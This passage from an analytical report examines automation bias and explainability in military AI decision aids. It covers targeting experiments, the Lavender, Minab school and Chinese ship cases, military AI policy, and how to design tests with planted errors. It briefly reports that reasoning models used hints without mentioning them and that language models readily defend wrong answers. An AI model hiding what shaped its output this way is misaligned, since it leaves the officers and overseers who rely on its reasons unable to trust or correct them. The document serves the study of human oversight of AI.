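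A compromise would be to give each officer a long run of sound plans followed by one bad one. This requires about 350 officers per group, for perhaps an hour or two each, and measures what they do after they have come to trust the software. The bad plans should contain several kinds of error, some visible in the explanation, like the missing rain symbol, and others involving something the explanation omits. If officers with explanations caught more of the visible errors but fewer of the others, an experiment that used only visible errors would not detect the harm.

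## Soldiers' decisions about targets, in experiments and in reported operations

Researchers have tested how soldiers and cadets judge, with help from software, whether a person, a building or an aircraft is a target, which is a narrower decision than choosing a plan. In the largest of these experiments, Israeli personnel trusted software less than they trusted human analysts. Press reports about the war in Gaza describe almost the opposite, with officers approving a computer's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

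### A replica of a real targeting aid

Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026), in *Black Box Warfare*, ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a copy of the screens and functions of a real AI targeting aid. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). According to the abstract, adding "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations.

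Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. Giving participants more detailed information "eliminated" this gap. The team found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. He also complains, with some justice, that legal scholars have repeated the fear of rubber-stamping so often that it is becoming conventional wisdom without evidence.

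However, comparing AI advice with human advice doesn't show whether people accept too much of either. Suppose an officer approves 95% of the strikes that human analysts propose and 90% of those that software proposes. This would appear in a survey as algorithm aversion, but the officer is still approving nearly everything, including most of the software's mistakes.

### Different ways to close the gap

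Whether explanations improved anyone's judgement depends on how the gap closed. A reader's comment under Schneier's post, which cites figures from the paper, says the first experiment used strike scenarios and the second used strike scenarios with three points of source data. If everyone in the second experiment saw the source data, the researchers did not randomise who saw an explanation, and estimating its effect would mean comparing two experiments that may have differed in other ways. If "eliminated" means that the second experiment found no statistically significant gap, a smaller gap may have remained.

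Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives the approval rates. "Reduces algorithmic aversion" suggests that people approved more of the software's strikes once they saw the data. But the gap between approval of software and human proposals would also narrow if the extra detail made people approve fewer of the strikes human officers proposed, which would fit the phrase "more thoughtful evaluations" rather well.

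In the invented figures below, half of the proposed strikes are sound and half unsound. The overall gap starts at 12 points and falls to zero in three ways.

| | AI's sound strikes approved | AI's unsound strikes approved | Human officers' sound strikes approved | Human officers' unsound strikes approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source data | 60% | 40% | 72% | 52% |
| Data help people judge the AI's advice | 84% | 40% | 72% | 52% |
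| Data make people readier to accept any AI advice | 72% | 52% | 72% | 52% |
| Data make people warier of human advice | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

Without the data, people's ability to tell sound AI advice from unsound (d′) is about 0.5. It rises to about 1.25 if the data help them judge the advice, and otherwise hardly changes. A researcher who looked only at the gap could not tell which had happened, and in the second case people approve more unsound strikes.

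The experiment could distinguish less aversion from better calibrated trust only if some of the recommended strikes were wrong. Shereshevsky mentions none, and the abstract describes no measure of accuracy. A planted error would be enough, such as a file that combines the records of two men with the same name.

Source data are also hard to check in a survey. RoboLeader's users could compare its reasons with their commander's messages. If participants in the Israeli experiments had no second source, they could judge only whether the data looked convincing. Another reader of Schneier's post asks how someone who sees an input can know it is complete. A system could show three accurate data points that favour a strike and omit a fourth that would rule it out.

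### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Two American studies did include wrong advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, after answering, they read a recommendation from an algorithm or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

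Participants were not told the reasons for a recommendation. They read that the algorithm or analyst had identified the aircraft as friendly, for example, and had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. This described the source in general, whereas an explanation would have named the wing or tail shape that led to the answer, which participants could have compared with the picture. The study therefore tests reliance on AI but provides no evidence about how explanations affect it.

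This study is also the basis for Romeo and Conti's point that people with a moderate knowledge of AI rely on it too much. People with the least AI background changed their answer after the algorithm's advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to a peak of 25% among people with more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. But these figures count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they don't by themselves show that overreliance was highest in the middle group.

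People's preference for human or AI advice depended on what they had read about the source. They followed the human analyst most when the sources were described as thoroughly tested, but followed the algorithm more when the sources were described as still being tested. This could partly explain the Israeli result, if the personnel assumed that an intelligence officer was fully trained but did not know how well the software had been tested.

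Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, again without explanations. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after any advice | 23% | 14% |
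| Changed to the AI's wrong answer in the easier rounds (adjusted for differences between the groups) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| 95% interval for that figure | 15.0–21.3% | 4.4–12.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. That difference is fairly secure, even though it rests on only 20 such mistakes by cadets, but the reason for it is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI make cadets better calibrated, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. A simpler possibility is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. The public's practice score of 52% is barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick with their first answer. The researchers controlled for practice scores, but a score out of five measures skill too roughly to remove its influence entirely.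 How much people knew about AI also did not significantly predict their mistakes, which counts against the idea that AI training protected the cadets.

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* overstates the evidence, because nobody assigned some cadets to receive training and others to go without it. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

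### An inflated count of algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. By their count, cadets rejected the AI's correct advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds and the public did so in 45.1%, but both figures are almost certainly too high.

The researchers' count of 229 rejections of right advice by cadets probably includes every cadet who did not change an answer. A cadet who correctly called the aircraft friendly, read that the AI agreed and kept the same answer would then count as averse to algorithms. The percentage for cadets uses 516 rounds as its denominator, about the number of all easier rounds in which they received AI advice. Roughly half of those recommendations, or 258, would have been right. If all 229 were real rejections, cadets would have turned down nearly nine in ten right answers on a task that most of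 them could do.

The same counts give a rough estimate of how each group responded to right and wrong advice. If half the recommendations were right, cadets changed their answer in about 11% of the rounds with right advice and 8% of those with wrong advice, compared with about 10% and 18% for the public. Cadets seem to have followed right advice about as often as the public, although fewer of them needed correcting, and wrong advice much less often, so they were not simply more stubborn. The paper's main conclusion is therefore sounder than its figures for aversion.

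Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested, while this made practically no difference to the young people in the public sample. The description could not help anyone tell which answers were right, because the researchers assigned right and wrong answers to both kinds of source at random. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in real life it probably would be, since tested software should make fewer mistakes.

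### Labels on a weapon camera

An Australian experiment found that AI made no detectable difference. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recruited 81 trainee officers, most in their third year at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played the gunner of a remote weapon, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and watched 12 filmed clips of about 20 seconds each. A stranger appeared in each clip, carrying a rifle or a camera in one setting and a gun or a phone in the other. The trainees could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

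Some clips had boxes and labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The trainees chose about as well with correct labels, wrong labels or no labels. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees were confident enough in what they could see for themselves to give the labels little weight. The experiment covered just under a thousand decisions, so it could easily have missed an effect of a few percentage points, but it would probably have detected a strong tendency to believe the labels.

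The labels named objects that the trainees could see, and were not explanations or recommendations to shoot. The trainees could check each label at a glance, and they had no other task, unlike Skitka's students, who also had to use a joystick. The trainees' result may apply to a soldier looking at a clear picture of a man with a phone, but we can infer little from it about an officer who receives a name and an address from software that has searched millions of records the officer will never see.

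### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is one such system. According to Kahn and colleagues, Israel used it and another system, Gospel, to generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. There is no serious dispute that Israel used Lavender, but there is about how carefully people reviewed its output.

The main allegation comes from the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, which reported that early in the war, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender despite evidence that as many as 10% of its identifications were wrong (summarised in Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*). According to a passage from *Black Box Warfare*, quoted by a reader under Schneier's post, Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks, and many operators reportedly approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

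Kahn and colleagues, citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, conclude that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. The two accounts are partly compatible, because if a commander has already decided that a certain level of confidence is enough, the person who reviews each name has little left to decide and may review it quickly.

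Even if the 20-second figure is right, it doesn't prove overreliance. RoboLeader's users rejected most wrong suggestions in about three seconds when they saw a reason, while doctors who spent about 20 seconds on each chest X-ray missed most of the AI's errors. To judge overreliance, we would need to know whether the screen showed anything a person could check in the time, and these accounts don't describe what Lavender's users saw. The replica in *Black Box Warfare* might indicate what was on the screen, but the abstract doesn't name the system it copies, and the researchers may have added the source data themselves.

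### The Minab school and changes to Maven

On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, a US missile struck an elementary school in the city of Minab. According to Keating, the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military struck about 1,000 targets that day with the help of the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built to bring together intelligence and help commanders choose targets. Georgia Tech (2026), citing *The Washington Post*, reports that the military combined Maven with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to identify and prioritise targets.

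The role of the software in the strike on the school is unclear. Keating writes that outdated data in the system probably caused the strike. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* also attributes it to old intelligence, doubts that AI was the source of the failure, and says that human operators validated the strike with satellite imagery. If that is right, someone checked the target and didn't recognise the school.

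Nobody has reported what explanation, if any, accompanied the target. The system included a language model, which could easily write a rationale, but that doesn't mean it wrote one for this strike or that anyone read it. Even a faithful explanation might not have helped. If it had said that a certain database listed the building as part of a military compound, it would have described the software's reasoning accurately without showing what the building had become. The date of the database entry would have been more useful, although RoboLeader's users caught fewer errors when the display also showed how old a report was.

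According to Keating, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that Palantir had upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This should reduce the number of wrong recommendations, but it may not help a person spot those that remain.

A second source of evidence could help officers spot the ones that remain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir demonstration of software that combines data from several sources to show whether civilians are in or beside a proposed target. The demonstration took place at a trade event, so it is not evidence of what Maven's users could see on the day of the strike.

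### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the third case, CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran because an intelligence report claimed it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Keating, an analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, and the intelligence report was "entirely false". Military aircraft were in the air before anyone discovered the mistake, and one of CNN's sources believed the incident "almost started a war".

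Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias. He may be right, but he also notes that CNN did not establish how the analyst had used AI or how the error came to light. The case would clearly fit the definition if the software invented the cargo and the analyst believed it. The fit is less clear if the analyst asked a leading question, or used AI only to write up a conclusion reached another way.

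The case is useful mainly because it involves more than one reader. Whatever the AI showed the analyst, the commanders who sent the aircraft presumably saw an intelligence report with an analyst's name on it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to pass on how uncertain their sources were, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from. An explanation shown only to the analyst doesn't help the officer who gives the order. That officer may not know that software contributed to the report, and so would have no reason to feel algorithm aversion.

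| Case | Best supported | Alleged, disputed or unknown | Explanation that users saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender, Gaza | Israel used it to recommend targets | Approvals within 20 seconds, an error rate of up to 10% | Unknown |
| Minab school | A US missile hit the school on a day when Maven helped to speed up strikes | Outdated data as the cause, Maven's part in choosing this target | Unknown |
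| Chinese ship | CNN reported a false assessment by an analyst who used AI | How the analyst used the AI, how close the ship came to being boarded | Unknown |

These cases can't show how common such errors are, because journalists hear about strikes that kill children and missions that someone has to call off, but seldom about bad recommendations that an officer quietly rejects.

People can also make mistakes by rejecting software that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own wrong judgement.

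### How reluctance and rapid approval can both be true

Even if the reports about Lavender are right, the Israeli experiments can also be accurate, partly because the two concern different things. The experiments compared approval of AI advice with approval of human advice. The allegation about Lavender concerns how fast people approved its suggestions, and doesn't compare that with how fast they would have approved an analyst's. Someone can prefer human advice and still approve nearly everything the software proposes.

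People may also behave differently in a study than they would in a war. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the Israeli team's project plan, describes an experimental survey with simulated decisions. As one of Schneier's readers points out, participants who know that researchers are studying AI and civilian deaths have a reason to appear careful. But they could also be less careful, because nobody dies if they approve the wrong strike. No one has measured either effect.

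The number of decisions is probably more important. Shereshevsky illustrates the change in scale by comparing a human-led process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 in a day. One officer reviewing every target, working eight hours a day, would have two or three working days for each target from the first and under ten minutes for each from the second. Reviewing Lavender's reported 37,000 targets for ten minutes each would take one person about 770 eight-hour days. At 20 seconds each, it would take about 26 days. An officer who distrusts the software might still have no time to act on that. Experiments have found that people with less time follow AI advice more closely.

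According to the reader who cites the paper's figures, participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy also approved more strikes. Such anger would raise approval whatever the source of the advice, so it could coexist with a preference for human analysts. Shereshevsky, too, worries about deeply hostile conflicts. He argues that armed forces have never attacked every target the laws of war allow, partly because they could not find or reach them all, and that fast software removes this limit. Even a reviewer who never approved a wrong target could then contribute to far more destruction. He presents the argument as theoretical and leaves open whether states would have destroyed much less without the software.

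Operators may not be the ones who decide how much to trust a decision aid. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing procedures require more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, personnel will over-rely on it even if no operator is biased. Horowitz and Kahn give the example of the Patriot missile system, whose failures in automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. They attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Surveying soldiers one at a time about whether they would approve a strike does not capture such practices. An armed force could learn more from its own records if its software logs how long each reviewer spent on a target, which evidence they opened and how often they refused approval.

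## What explainability rules for military decision aids would do to reliance

None of the main American and allied rules on military AI clearly requires software to explain each recommendation to the person who must accept or reject it. The rules require people to understand the systems they use, but mostly don't specify who needs to understand what, or when. They are therefore little help in guessing what the people who approved targets in Gaza and Iran saw on their screens.

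### What the rules require

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI. The "traceable" principle requires "relevant personnel" to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, how it was developed and how to operate it. It also requires methods, data sources and documentation that auditors can inspect. Engineers and auditors could satisfy nearly all of this without a planning officer seeing an explanation. A newer Pentagon instruction, which covers programmers' tools and not decision aids as such, also treats traceability as record-keeping. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams that build software with AI have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used since September 2026.

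The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is firmer but narrower. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technologies and data sources. The directive therefore requires that people be able to give an explanation, perhaps at an inquiry, but it doesn't require the weapon to provide one before it fires.

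Software that drafts an air mission plan isn't a weapon in the usual sense, so the directive probably doesn't cover it, though that could change. US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Defense Secretary how an updated directive would prevent friendly fire caused by the "targeting recommendations" of decision-support software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes what it would take to treat the whole chain of software behind a strike as a weapon system.

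NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle of "explainability and traceability", which requires military AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, quotes it in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). He complains that NATO recommitted to the principle in its revised strategy without setting any goals for it.

Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024, puts an earlier set of ethical principles into practice. One principle requires relevant individuals to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and requires designers to build in ways for them to gain it. A recommended plan is an output, and the officer who approves it is surely a relevant individual, so this principle comes closest to requiring an explanation at the moment of decision. But a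 developer could argue that a training course provides appropriate understanding.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States and other countries adopted in November 2023, never mentions explainability. Sullivan writes that it commits states only to transparent and auditable methods, data and documentation. But it also asks them to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand what the technology can and can't do, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias.

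| Text | Standing in late 2026 | Who must understand what | Explanation due with each recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US "traceable" principle (2020) | Policy, with no public sign of withdrawal | Relevant personnel: the technology, its development and its operation | No |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding within the department, but under revision | Trained operators: the controls. Relevant personnel: technologies and data sources | No, and it covers only weapons |
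| NATO principle (2021) | Policy, kept in the revised strategy | Not specified | Not specified |
| JSP 936 (2024) | Binding within the UK ministry | Relevant individuals: systems and their outputs | Possibly |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Not legally binding | Defence personnel: methods and data. Users and approvers: capabilities and limits | No |

These texts rely heavily on the word "appropriate." *Through a Glass, Darkly*, an essay on transparency and military AI, notes that there are no clear guidelines on how well commanders must understand the systems they use.

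### What changed in 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 changed the pace of adoption more than it changed the wording of these rules. It calls for an "AI-first" force, which Military Times reports means redesigning workflows and operational concepts around current AI. If staffs reorganise their work to match the speed of the software, they will probably have less time to review each recommendation, whatever explanations the rules require.

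In June, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 replaced a Biden administration memorandum and gave the Defense Secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the new memorandum as a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. The deadline passed in early September with no public sign of a new directive, and Military Times still described the 2023 version as current when it covered a congressional hearing later that month.

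Congress has concentrated on who makes the decision. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. But an officer with full authority can still approve everything an AI recommends. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the September hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control."

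It is also unclear how closely developers follow the existing guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about six tenets that a 2021 memo derived from the ethical principles. Most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow them. Four officials said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The GAO official who directed the review pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal instruction.

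### The argument that a rule would make automation bias worse

Someone who opposes explainability requirements could argue as follows:

1. A rule requires an explanation with every recommendation.
2. The cheapest way for a developer to comply is to add a one-sided rationale.
3. Such rationales make people accept more wrong recommendations.
4. Military staffs don't have time to check the rationales against other evidence.
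5. Therefore, staffs accept more errors under the rule than without it.

None of the five texts contains the rule this argument assumes. Officials could still create one when they turn a principle into a contract. They might replace "Relevant individuals must appropriately understand the output", which is hard to test, with "the system shall give a written justification for each recommendation", which takes a minute to check on a screen. The argument is therefore a warning about how someone might apply the principles, and only a weak objection to the principles themselves.

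A one-sided rationale would plausibly be the easiest way to comply, but there is no direct evidence for this. If a planning tool already includes a language model, a paragraph in favour of each plan takes one more prompt. Showing the officer the tanker's current status requires a connection to the maintenance database, which may be on a separate classified network. But a route planner that has already calculated the fuel for each leg could display those figures about as easily as it could describe them. Nobody seems to have studied which option military developers choose.

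There is moderate evidence that rationales make the public accept more errors. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about seven points on average. The evidence for trained professionals is weaker and does not show the same effect. Radiologists who read a model's reasoning accepted about as many wrong diagnoses as those who saw only its answer. When people had other information to compare with a reason, as in the RoboLeader convoys, a reason of a few words helped them reject bad advice. The third premise is therefore most likely to be true when the officer has nothing to compare the rationale with, but nobody has tested it on officers reviewing whole plans.

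The claim about time is well supported for some military jobs but not all. Mysyshyn told Congress that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. This is testimony, not a measurement, but it fits experiments in which people with less time followed AI advice more closely. A headquarters planning an operation over three days has more time. In the Air Force's DASH-3 trial, software saved about 18 minutes, which a commander could use to check recommendations or to demand more plans. The 2026 strategy seems to encourage the latter.

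Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the number of errors that staffs accept depends on both how many the software makes and how often people accept them. Suppose 6% of plans are wrong and officers accept half of those, so three bad plans in every 100 get through. If explanations raise the acceptance rate to 60% but also help engineers cut the share of wrong plans by a sixth, to 5%, three still get through. An explanation that a second model writes afterward is unlikely to help engineers do this, because it may describe nothing they can fix.

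### When more acceptance would be a gain

Greater acceptance would help where soldiers reject too much good advice. If the software in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments was as good as the intelligence officers, some of the Israeli personnel's reluctance to follow it was a mistake.

Suppose a rationale raises acceptance of wrong plans by ten points, and 80% of the aid's plans are right. Under the break-even formula, a rise of only 2.5 points in acceptance of right plans offsets this if both kinds of error do equal harm. If accepting a wrong plan does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, acceptance of right plans must rise by 25 points, which is impossible if officers already accept more than three-quarters of them. The reply is therefore fairly convincing for routine supply routes but weak for targets, where accepting a wrong plan can kill the wrong people.

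### Explanations before and after the decision

Explanations can also help people who aren't under pressure to approve anything. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, ask whether armed forces can lawfully use AI whose workings people can't follow. They write mainly about robots and exclude software that only supports tactical decisions, but much of their reasoning applies to both.

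The arguments for explainability cover a weapon's development, its use and the aftermath of an attack. Before adopting a weapon, a state needs good reason to believe that it can distinguish military targets from civilians. Tests can't cover every situation, and software that gives a right answer in a test may have learnt something that will fail elsewhere, so it helps if engineers can see why it gave that answer. Before an attack, the commander must predict the likely harm to civilians. Afterwards, the state must investigate violations and prevent them from happening again, which is difficult if nobody can tell what went wrong in a system that other units are still using.

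Opacity can also protect people from blame, because courts seldom punish anyone for a result they couldn't foresee. Kwik and Van Engers give the example of Coscia, a US trader convicted of using an algorithm to manipulate the market with false bids. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for a program to do this. If he had only asked for profit and the algorithm had learnt the trick by itself, it would have been much harder to prove intent. An officer whose planning software had learnt to route aircraft over a neutral country might have a similar defence.

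Kwik and Van Engers conclude that a state arguably can't comply with the law of war if it uses fully opaque weapons. However, they don't recommend explanations at the moment of use, which they think "would probably not be reasonable or efficient". Few commanders have the expertise to follow an algorithm's workings, and none has the time during an attack. The commander instead needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in the situation at hand, plus firm instructions about where not to use it. They cite the Patriot accidents in Iraq, in which the operators had never learnt about the system's weaknesses because its designers had paid too little attention to finding them.

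The philosopher Wood (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in *Explainable AI in the military domain*. He argues that explainability mainly benefits the engineers who design a system or investigate new faults in it. He thinks close teamwork matters far more for the people who deploy it. In his view, they should have enough experience with the system to predict its behaviour and respond well, even without a full explanation. He also warns that calling a system explainable may lead users to think it leaves less room for mistakes, which resembles the competence-cue account of why explanations persuade.

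Wood's view suits a machine that does similar things every day in front of the same crew. It is less convincing for planning software. An officer who has seen fifty of its plans may predict that it will choose the northern route without knowing whether that route is safe today. Predicting where the software fails would help more. For example, an officer who knows that it reads the tanker table only once a day will know to call the squadron. Training can teach this, as Wood, Kwik and Van Engers would want. But the RoboLeader results count against leaving explanations entirely to the engineers.

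### Whether the commander needs reasons too

Sullivan argues that the commander does need an explanation, because the law of war depends on the commander's own judgement. Before attacking a civilian, for example, combatants must honestly determine from the available facts that the person is taking a direct part in hostilities. They must also do what is feasible to verify that a target is military. Sullivan doubts that a commander can do either without knowing what information led the software to its output and how it weighed that information.

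For both of these duties, much of what the commander lacks is facts. A screen showing the phone record and the two sightings behind a recommendation would supply some of them, while a fluent argument that the person is "very likely" a combatant wouldn't. Sullivan's case therefore supports requiring evidence much better than it supports requiring rationales. He assumes that commanders who can interpret an output can also assess it, but the experiments suggest that this depends on whether they have the means and time to check it.

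The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Sullivan worries that software could weigh the two without the commander seeing how. An explanation could show how the software weighed them, but the commander would still start from the machine's answer to a question that the law leaves to people. It might be safer for the software to estimate the harm and leave the comparison to the commander.

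In the War on the Rocks essay *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019), a lawyer who specialises in the law of war, objects that people can't explain their own decisions very well either. In one experiment she describes, students who had memorised the words "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. They gave other reasons, such as liking the box, and never mentioned the words. In another, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes handed them the wrong photograph. Only a quarter noticed, and the rest readily explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

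Kovite's military example is the American attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, which killed about 40 people. The intended target was a similar-looking building nearby. A crew member asked whether the people outside might be civilians, and the person directing the aircrew from the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. The reply only repeated the mistaken belief that this was the right building, though it sounded like a reason.

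She argued that if DARPA's programme succeeded, explainable AI could be easier to correct than human judgement. She thought a machine was unlikely to reason in a circle like that. Later evidence counts against this part of her argument. Language models readily defend wrong answers, and Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models often used a hint without mentioning it, much as the students failed to mention what had influenced their choice of detergent.

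But an investigator can test software without relying on its explanations. They can remove the tanker from the data, run the planner again and see whether it still recommends the northern route, which nobody can do with an officer's mind. For this to work, the developer must have kept the exact inputs and the version of the model. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that small changes in input can greatly change what statistical AI produces, and that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. The American version of traceability, with its records of models and data, may therefore be more useful to an investigator than a rationale saved at the time.

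### Requiring evidence that an officer can check

A better explainability rule could require more than an easily written paragraph of explanation. For example, it could require each recommended plan to come with a list of the facts that must be true for the plan to work, the source of each fact, and a warning if a later report contradicts one of them.

An inspector could test whether such a list is faithful by changing the facts one at a time. If making the tanker unavailable changes the plan, but the tanker wasn't on the list, the list is incomplete. If the list includes a weather report, but changing the report never changes the plan, the list is padded. A paragraph of prose is much harder to test this way because it may contain no specific claim about the software.

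The rule would have drawbacks. Developers would need access to several databases, and some sources are too secret to show every officer who reviews a plan. A long list could also lead to mistakes, since RoboLeader's users made more of them when the display also showed the time of each report. And a list can only compare the reports that the software receives, so it can't reveal a radar that the enemy has hidden from every source.

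Like any rule about what appears on the screen, this one also depends on a guess about how officers will respond. Results have surprised researchers often enough that measuring the response would be better than guessing.

### Testing the officer and the aid together

An alternative rule would let developers choose the form of the explanation but would set a standard for the decisions people make with it. Before an armed force adopted a decision aid, officers like those who would use it would review a series of plans, some with planted errors, on the normal screen and in the normal amount of time. The aid would pass only if officers rejected enough of the bad plans and accepted enough of the good ones. Without the requirement to accept good plans, a developer could pass the test by showing so many warnings that officers rejected everything.

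The testers would also show the same plans without explanations to a second group of officers, chosen at random. If the explanations made officers accept more bad plans, the developer would have to improve or remove the explanations. Someone other than the developer should write the errors and keep them secret, because a developer who knew them could tune the explanations to reveal those mistakes. The errors should be of several kinds, including some that the explanations don't address.

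This would measure how well someone supervising several AI systems can recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it does harm, which Mysyshyn questioned at the hearing. She recommended testing under realistic time pressure and checking whether operators can interrupt the system. The testers would have to repeat the exercise after major updates, because a new language model could change the rationale for every plan without changing the plans, and a test of the software alone would not detect this.

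Airports already do something similar, using software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. This helps keep screeners alert and shows how many weapons they miss. A headquarters could plant errors in its exercises throughout the year. Doing this in real operations would be reckless, because a bad plan that slipped through could get people killed.

### How many officers a test needs

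Suppose officers accept 50% of wrong plans without explanations, and the testers want to know whether explanations raise this to 60%. The usual standards are an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, called power, and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If F₁ and F₂ are the two acceptance rates, the number of judgements of wrong plans needed in each group is about

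n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [F₁(1 − F₁) + F₂(1 − F₂)] / (F₂ − F₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Here the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 384. More exact versions give 388, so 390 is a sensible target. Smaller effects need far more data. Detecting a seven-point rise from 50%, about the average effect in Kim and colleagues' experiment, takes nearly 800 judgements per group.

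These figures assume that every judgement is independent, as if each came from a different officer. In practice, a test would ask each officer to judge several wrong plans, and a trusting officer will tend to accept most of them. Five judgements from one person therefore contain less information than one judgement from each of five people. To correct for this, the testers multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

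where m is the number of wrong plans that each officer sees, and ρ measures how alike one officer's judgements are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than those of different officers, and 1 if each officer treats every wrong plan the same way. Nobody knows ρ for courses of action, so the table gives the number of officers needed in each group for two guesses.

| Wrong plans per officer | Officers per group if ρ = 0.1 | Officers per group if ρ = 0.3 |
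|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | 390 |
| 5 | 110 | 172 |
| 10 | 75 | 145 |
| 20 | 57 | 131 |

Showing each officer five wrong plans instead of one greatly reduces the number of officers the test needs. Adding more wrong plans after that helps less, and if ρ is 0.3, the test needs at least 117 officers per group however many plans each one reviews. More wrong plans also make the test either longer or less realistic. If 5% of the plans are wrong, an officer has to review 100 to see five errors, which takes more than eight hours at five minutes each.

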